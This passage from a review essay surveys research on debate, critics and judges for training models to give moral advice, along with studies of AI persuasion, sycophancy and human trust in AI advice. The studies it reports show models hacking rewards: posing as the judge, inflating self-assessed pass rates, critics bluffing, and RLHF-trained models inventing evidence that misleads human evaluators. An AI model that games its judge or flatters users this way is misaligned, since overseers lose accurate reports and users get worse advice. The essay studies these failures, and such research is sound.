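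Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of the problems they used, so they had to handicap it by cutting its private reasoning short. A critic with few real errors to find has more to gain from inventing some. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues found the most extreme behaviour with a small Llama judge, and Kenton and colleagues' Bob began to bluff when they weakened the judge.

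### A judge that marks its own work

In Zhou's July 2026 experiment, which had no critic, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the solution. It then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model write its answers without reasoning first, which left many errors it could learn to make convincing.

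The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, the pass rate exceeds the accuracy by

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

When the policy's accuracy was about 0.20, the gap could not exceed 0.80, and it reached 0.74. When the policy reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and the measured gap was 0.09. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

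Training made the policy's wrong answers more convincing, not just its judging more lenient. A copy of the judge from before training accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy wrote before training and 89% of those it wrote after one round. Judges from other developers also accepted many of the wrong answers. When Zhou required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to all agree, the panel still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised this to 73%. All three models respond to what a plausible solution looks like, so a policy can learn to satisfy them at the same time.

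The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer as part of its check, but only about 1% when told to write down its own answer before considering the policy's. It could solve 93% of the problems, so it had the ability to catch the errors, but seeing the policy's answer had misled it. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. With this as the reward, the pass rate no longer drifted away from the policy's actual accuracy, but the policy didn't become more accurate.

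Having the judge write its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, it made a very small judge less reliable, because most of the judge's own programs were wrong. Self-play also doesn't always inflate the pass rate. When Zhou repeated it with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs that differed only in random seed.

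### Critics who know more than the judge

A critic can help only if it notices errors that the judge would miss. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training the models. They paired five capable models with weaker judges. In each debate, one copy of the capable model proposed a solution and another was free to agree or disagree.

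Compared with consultancy, debate raised the macro-F1 score of the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two they were about equally good. Being better than the judge at solving the problems was not enough, since all five debaters were, including the two that didn't help.

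The judges also differed in how they treated the criticism. In the successful pairs, reviewers found that judges had checked the claims themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that followed a debate. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it had started summarising the disagreement instead of examining the solution.

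Debate mostly helped the successful judges reject wrong solutions, and the critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the benefit. With only five pairs, the pattern could be a coincidence. The better critics were also always paired with the more careful judges, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

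Debate can do harm if neither side is right. In an earlier set of experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges who heard two confident but mistaken debaters tended to conclude that one of them must be correct. Reading the debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and about three quarters of these changes were for the worse. Speeches by two consultants who didn't answer each other changed fewer than 5% of verdicts. If two copies of a model share a mistake about a moral question, they could easily both defend wrong answers. A critic who may reject an answer without defending another makes it possible for the judge to reject both.

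### Estimating probabilities in practice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the estimator only has to judge how probable each part of a long argument is, rather than find the flaw in it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to hold these debates about long stories. Stronger models checked the last subclaim in each debate and supplied the correct labels for training.

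Bob's estimates didn't improve reliably. In a published transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, they stay near 50% at every step, even though Bob had access to the story. Alice's behaviour barely changed during training, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The proof that Bob can constrain a dishonest prover assumes that he is well calibrated, so it didn't apply to these debates.

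Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They argue that a game can have a good equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't find, and that this problem is structural rather than a matter of scale. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for only 120 steps, and models this small may be unable to split an argument sensibly. The debates were also too shallow to test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, as it is meant to.

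### Persuasion and overfitting

Rewarding a model for persuasion might have an advantage even on questions with known answers. A model rewarded for right answers can memorise them, while one rewarded for convincing a sceptical judge has to give reasons, which may carry over to new questions. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by evolving prompts, without changing any weights.

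The tournament started with 35 short instructions in seven styles, including logic, flattery and deception. Qwen 2.5 models followed these instructions while debating questions about stories. Each round eliminated the worse half of the instructions, and a model wrote variations on the rest. One version of the tournament favoured instructions that won debates, while the other favoured pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the right answer.

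After 20 generations, the instructions selected for persuasion usually had a smaller gap between their accuracy on the training questions and on new ones than those selected for truth. The largest difference was almost 14 percentage points. A smaller gap doesn't always mean better answers, since a method that scores 70% in both settings has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% in training and 72% on new questions, but is less accurate in both. In this experiment, selection for truth often led to higher training scores, but selection for persuasion frequently matched or beat it on new questions, which is the more relevant result.

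Some of the training sets had only three questions, so a method that selects for right answers is bound to fit quirks of those questions. With 100 questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better when selected for truth. Besides their goals, the two versions differed in scoring, since one scored single competitors and the other scored cooperating pairs. In one run, logical instructions led for most of the tournament, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues themselves advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

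### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs of the training experiments. The judge in the third column is "frozen" if its weights did not change while the policy learned.

| Experiment | Opponent | Judge | Last word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Defends a rival answer | Frozen | Nobody; both speak at once | Verdicts became more accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, baseline | None | Frozen | Alice | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
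| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, debate | Critic with a word limit | Frozen | Critic | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Wells and colleagues | Critic | Frozen | Critic | Answers improved, verdicts got worse |
| Zhou | None | The policy itself | Policy | Approval rose, accuracy did not |

The best evidence is about the effect of adding an opponent, because Kenton and colleagues did this while keeping the policy, judge and problems the same. If nobody can point out a trick such as posing as the judge, Alice can use it without penalty. The opponent also needs limits, because it is just as likely to exploit the judge as Alice is.

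Freezing the judge keeps the standard fixed, so a developer who sees approval rise knows that the answers have changed rather than the judge. Freezing does not prevent hacking, however, and the policy in Kenton and colleagues' baseline exploited a frozen judge.

The order of speaking seems to matter more after training than before it. In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, judges did measurably no better or worse when untrained debaters spoke in turn than when they spoke simultaneously. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned to hold its attack until nobody could respond. But Bob also had the last word in the successful mathematics experiment, so speaking last can't be enough to ruin a debate. Speaking last becomes dangerous when the judge is too weak to check a final accusation, which would also explain why Alice's reply helped only with the weakened judge.

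Word limits matter for a similar reason, since a judge that can't check a long critique may reward it simply for looking thorough.

### Conditions a moral question can meet

A developer who wants to train a model on questions like what to do about the friend's false expense claims can copy much of the successful design. The developer can supply a critic, freeze the judge, limit the length of the critiques and let Alice reply. The developer can also let the critic reject her advice without defending the opposite, so that the judge does not have to choose between reporting the friend this week and never mentioning the matter again.

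Verified quotations can settle what the staff handbook requires, but not how much weight to give the user's promise. The encouraging results on hidden stories should therefore apply to disputes about the facts of a case, but there is much less reason to expect them to apply to judgments about how much each consideration matters.

It is hard to establish whether the critic detects errors better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues could measure this in advance because they knew which solutions were wrong. For moral advice, a developer could plant errors, such as a misquoted rule or an assumption that the user's message contradicts, and count how many the critic and the judge each find. A critic that did well on this test might still be no better than the judge at recognising that an answer gives loyalty too much weight.

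Zhou's remedy is the hardest to transfer to ethics. If the judge writes down its own verdict on the fraud question before reading Alice's, and then accepts only answers that match, Alice earns her reward by guessing the judge's opinion. This does little harm in school mathematics, because the judge's own answer is right 93% of the time, but nobody knows how often it would be right about a moral dilemma.

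Kenton and colleagues expect that, without an objective standard, a judge will find it substantially harder to distinguish persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Some failures would still be visible. If Bob wins almost every debate about workplace dilemmas, including those where Alice's advice is plainly sensible, the developer can see that he wins whether or not her advice is good. A steady rise in the judge's approval of Alice would be harder to interpret, since the approval Zhou's self-judging policy gave itself also rose steadily without the policy becoming more accurate.

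## Studies of people who read or argue with models

In most of the experiments described so far, a model judged the arguments. A developer who distrusts such a judge could ask people instead, but it isn't clear what their approval would show. Suppose the user whose friend made false expense claims reads a model's advice to report him. The user may like the advice and rate it as useful or trustworthy, and may also believe it and give up a plan to stay silent. Neither reaction shows that the advice is right. Studies of moral advice measure whether people like the advice and sometimes whether they believe it. The studies that can measure whether an answer is right are mostly about political facts, reading or programming.

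### Ratings beside a professional ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. Nobody has an answer key for these dilemmas, so the correctness ratings measure only how correct the advice seemed to the raters.

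Good writing alone could produce such ratings. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations higher than those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style and notes that undergraduates wrote the human explanations.

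In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tried to make GPT-4's style closer to Appiah's by giving it one of his replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have memorised his answers. In a pilot study, 17 academics and clergy, 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online assessed the advice without knowing who had written it.

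Some participants rated one piece of advice at a time. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other participants saw both answers and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The share was 59.6% among the online recruits, 55.5% among the academics and clergy, and 51.3% among the MBA students, but only the online recruits' preference was statistically significant. Only 11 academics and clergy compared the two answers, so the pilot can't show whether trained readers notice flaws that others miss.

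In the main study, 642 online recruits considered the same dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because participants who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which advice was more useful. The difference between the last two rows is easier to interpret because the advice and the question were identical. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's figure by about seven percentage points.

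*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has one author at Google DeepMind, found a similar bias. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. An early version, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), had 230 participants. They guessed the source better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the models'. But they agreed less with justifications they believed a model had written, even when a person had written them.

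Typos, length and words such as "lives" and "save" also influenced whether people agreed. Participants tended to reject cost-benefit arguments, possibly because they expected a machine to argue that way. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes a study with a similar result, in which people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian and trusted them less for it. Training a model on such ratings might therefore teach it to avoid utilitarian arguments, even sound ones.

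Meincke and colleagues noticed that directness may also influence readers. In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants chose the AI less often once they had seen its advice. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract. Four cases are too few to establish that readers prefer direct advice. If they do, they might approve of the "must" and "should" that the tournament of arguments encouraged, even though the trained model still sided with whoever told the story.

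Appiah attributes GPT-4's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", according to Terwiesch's account of their correspondence, quoted in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026). Advice close to a culture's average opinion will please most of its members, including on questions where the culture is wrong.

Raters who see only one answer also can't tell how stable it is, even if they find the advice excellent. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation.

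### Following advice from a distrusted source

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules. Low trust ratings therefore don't prove that a model has little influence.

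*Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 participants accepted ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily with an ethical justification than without one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. If this holds more widely, the number of readers who adopt a model's conclusion is a poor measure of the quality of its argument, because many would have adopted the conclusion without the argument.

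*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a study in which Tomaino and Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that the other party was a chatbot and others that it was a person. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI had either no real opinion or a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

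This can perhaps be reconciled with the bias against machine-written justifications, since someone may think less of a chatbot's opinion and still not bother to dispute it. Garcia and colleagues' participants judged a finished text, while Tomaino's had to decide whether an objection was worth making. The exercise question is also very different from a moral dilemma, where people may care more about defending their position. If the effect extends to ethics, people who judge a model's moral argument by talking to the model will test it less thoroughly than they would a friend's. A second model acting as critic could raise the objections they leave out.

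### Champion debaters against models

The best evidence on how much models can change people's opinions comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

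| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the ten positions themselves, researched them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

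The models' advantage came largely from speed and volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The researchers changed nothing else, so this is strong evidence that the models' lead depended on how much they could write.

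Accuracy seemed to matter much less. The researchers checked the claims automatically and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. Their sense that it had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These links are correlational, but they make it doubtful that readers would penalise a persuasive falsehood.

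Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving to charity is a moral matter, but the experiment did not test whether donors had heard a good argument for it.

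None of these models had special training in persuasion for the experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same lead author, tested the effect of such training. As Simon (2026) describes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect more than making it larger did. Instructing it to include more information also made it more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference.

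The researchers checked 466,769 claims from these conversations. Training and prompting that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, so rewarding a model for being believed can make it wrong more often about political facts. An argument about the expenses fraud also contains factual claims, such as what the company's policy says or how often employers dismiss people for keeping quiet, and training on readers' reactions could make these less accurate too.

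### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing what happens when human approval is the goal of training. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward. The rewards for both tasks came from automatic stand-ins for human evaluators, such as a reward model that imitates people's preferences. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience evaluated answers from before and after training. Readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

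| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, human verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose in every case, but the share of right answers barely increased. The trained models became better at defending errors. In one answer, a model invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The models had also invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found it less convincing. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained ones', so carelessness doesn't explain the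 result.

These figures make it possible to estimate what approval is worth as evidence. If a share *a* of answers is right, and people accept a share *t* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

Suppose half the answers are right and people accept 75% of those, both before and after training. With the first row's figures for *f*, an accepted answer has a 62% chance of being right before training and 52% afterwards. Acceptance would then be almost useless as evidence that an answer is right, even though people would accept more answers. For moral arguments, nobody can measure *f* without first settling which arguments are wrong.

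However, the experiment has serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward answers for sounding plausible but could not check whether they were correct.

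They repeated the training for the first row of the table with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models. Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique on LessWrong that cutting long inputs is common and that real evaluators can't check long documents either.

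The criticism greatly weakens the case that ordinary training on human preferences makes models misleading. When a right answer is available and the reward can detect it, a model may do better by learning to find it. But moral questions resemble the flawed setup in that the judge often has nothing outside the argument to check it against. Unlike the reward model, a judge of moral arguments has their own convictions, which could help or mislead them. The people in the study had the passage to check against, yet they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

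### Advice that takes the user's side

Liking advice and benefiting from it conflict most clearly in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which shares some authors with the ELEPHANT benchmark, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The experiments compare people who received advice affirming their actions with people who received advice disapproving of those actions.

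In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit in which commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read one reply and rated how far they had been in the right on a seven-point scale. Those who read an affirming reply gave ratings 2.04 points higher in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 1.45 and 1.03 points lower.

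In the third, 800 people chatted live with an AI about a conflict from their own lives. Affirmation raised their sense of being in the right by 1.04 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49. The smaller effects are unsurprising, since people know much more about their own disputes and have usually made up their minds.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would train the model to take the user's side.

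One experiment also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgments just as much. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore make them trust it less without reducing its influence on them.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may have arisen because disapproving advice made people more self-critical. They also had no definitive standard for who was right. The imagined disputes relied on the opinion of Reddit commenters, and nobody established who was at fault in the real ones. Some participants in the live chat may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case it was right to affirm them. Even so, people in the Reddit cases became surer of a position that most outsiders had rejected, and they preferred the advice that made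 them surer.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of a single exchange. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed people for three weeks. Over that period, sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships, and dealing with other people came to feel like more work.

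## How a judge can tell a sound moral argument from a persuasive one

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. A judge who could check every premise and step could easily tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, but people who ask a model for moral advice often know less than it does about the relevant facts, law or philosophy. Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

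### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals by people qualified to assess the experts, including formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
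5. The experts' track records.

Goldman thought track records might be the most useful evidence for a layperson judging experts. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The other kinds of evidence are easier to misread. A layperson may notice that one expert answers every objection quickly and smoothly, but good coaching can produce the same fluency. Agreement among many experts means little if most of them just repeat what one of them says.

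The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that there is no independent check on who is good at moral judgment. People can find out whether an adviser has usually been right only by comparing the adviser's verdicts with their own moral judgments or those of someone they already trust. Someone who values loyalty above almost everything will therefore conclude that an adviser with the same priorities has an excellent record.

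Most of the evidence Goldman describes becomes weaker still when the expert is a model trained to win arguments. Training rewards whatever convinces the judge, including rebuttals that only sound decisive, so winning an exchange is a poor sign of being right unless the judge can check the disputed step. Agreement from other models adds little because they learned from similar text. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of models from three developers accepted more than half of a trained policy's wrong answers.

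A judge can still use evidence about interests, since the developer knows exactly what the reward was. This evidence gives the judge reason to be suspicious, but it can't show which of two debating copies of a model to believe, because both have the same incentive. A judge can still use a track record, but only for claims that somebody can check, such as what a staff handbook requires, and for moral questions that nobody disputes. A model could have a perfect record on these and still give loyalty too much weight in a hard case.

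Qualified people are the most reliable judges of moral arguments. A moral philosopher may see a gap in an argument that a layperson would miss, and training a model to persuade one judge does not make it equally good at fooling an expert. But philosophers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so developers want to know how well a model can judge arguments in their place.

### Wrong answers with a compliment attached

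Mathematics is a clean test of whether wording alone can influence a model judge, because persuasive wording, such as a compliment to the judge, doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six collections. They asked 14 language models to score each solution from 0 to 5, then added persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics and asked again.

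They used seven techniques. The table gives results for four of the judges on all six collections, which makes 24 combinations for each technique.

| Technique | What the added text claims | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
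| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves recognition | 23 | 2.34% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see its merit | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

All 14 judges were susceptible. Combining techniques increased the effect, and instructions meant to counter it only partly reduced it. But the effects were small. For example, the consistency technique raised the average score that Qwen 2.5 72B gave on one collection from 3.48 to 3.59. The last column leaves out combinations in which the score fell or stayed the same, so it overstates the typical effect. The judges were older models, and newer ones may resist such crude additions.

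But Hwang and colleagues wrote these sentences from templates, whereas reinforcement learning tries out thousands of versions to see which works best. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy learned to pose as the judge, a stronger trick that nobody had suggested to it.

This test is difficult to apply to ethics because some of the same appeals are relevant there. Hardship has no bearing on whether an equation is correct, but the friend who made false expense claims is behind on his rent, and that does bear on how the user should treat him. A judge that ignored every appeal to pity would be harder to manipulate but worse at moral judgment.

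### Hard cases in court

Judges in court have to be open to good arguments without simply siding with the more skilful lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models handle this tension. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that the cases were ones on which competent experts had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

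The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. An advocate that won much more than half the time must therefore have done so through its arguments, not because it had the better case. For two advocates that won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, Suttle and Lillis defined a judge's persuadability as

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, *p* is 0.25. Across all pairs of advocates, the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time.

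A good judge should also prefer better arguments, so these figures alone don't show a fault. Suttle and Lillis tested whether the judges were responding to legal content or to rhetorical form. In one experiment, an advocate argued against a copy of itself. One copy had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, while the other had seen only the facts. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, so content evidently mattered, but the effect was small. Its share of wins ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest figure was statistically significant by itself.

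They also compared American and Irish cases. If judges were responding to legal substance, they should distinguish more sharply between advocates in the American cases, since models probably know more about American law. The judges did so in 34 of 40 comparisons, though most of the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Both methods are indirect. A stricter test would keep the points in an argument the same and change only how well it is written.

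Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but the model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, which neither graduate did. The model judges were apparently responding to features that the graduates did not consider important.

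Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Almost every judge's verdicts varied much less when it decided the same case repeatedly without any arguments. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed 58% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, yet it chose the first party 51% of the time, so a test that looked only for a general preference for the first or second position would have found it unbiased.

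GPT-5 nano also had the lowest persuadability of the 20 judges, but this was because it couldn't tell which of the two advocates had the better argument, not because it judged independently. To check, Suttle and Lillis had the models decide each case without arguments, then gave them only an argument for the side they had rejected. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning.

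Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its verdict more often when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision (55% of the time) than when it was given only that argument (11%). Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which has less effect when two advocates disagree because the judge has no single user to please. A developer could reduce sycophancy in moral debates by presenting both arguments in one message and leaving out the judge's earlier opinion.

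### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

People who disagree about a moral question can sometimes agree on whether an objection is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test of model judges in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts that defend a position in ethics, politics, decision theory or AI safety, along with critiques of each text. Experts rated 951 critiques on seven scales, each from 0 to 1.

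| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can establish what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
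| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength measures how far a critique refutes the position. Suppose somebody gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish it. The conclusion has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason reduces this to 50%, a loss of a third, so an attack on that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only half refutes the reason, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

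Scoring critiques on separate scales makes it harder for them to earn credit by sounding impressive. A critique whose remarks are all true but irrelevant can score 1 for correctness and 0 overall. Appeals to authority don't count toward strength, so a critique that says "most philosophers reject this" without giving a reason earns no strength credit for it.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is mistaken, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

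A better critique finds the moral claim in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques begin with almost the same words and sound equally confident, so a judge can only tell them apart by working out which premise contains the hidden moral claim.

To measure how well experts agree, four to six people independently rated a sample of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Most of the large disagreements disappeared. In one case, raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, which suggests that an argument can be easier to judge than a conclusion.

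One of the three large disagreements that remained depended on a moral intuition. The critique argued that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than one whose government removed their legs at birth. Raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how convincing they found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. One person rated nearly everything in the dataset, so it reflects her judgment more than anyone else's.

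The models of 2025 came fairly close to the experts at rating critiques. On the 209 critiques that two of the experts both rated, the experts' ratings differed from each other by 0.139 on a combined measure, while the ratings from GPT-5, the best model, differed from the main rater's by 0.208. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes improved its ratings and sometimes made them worse.

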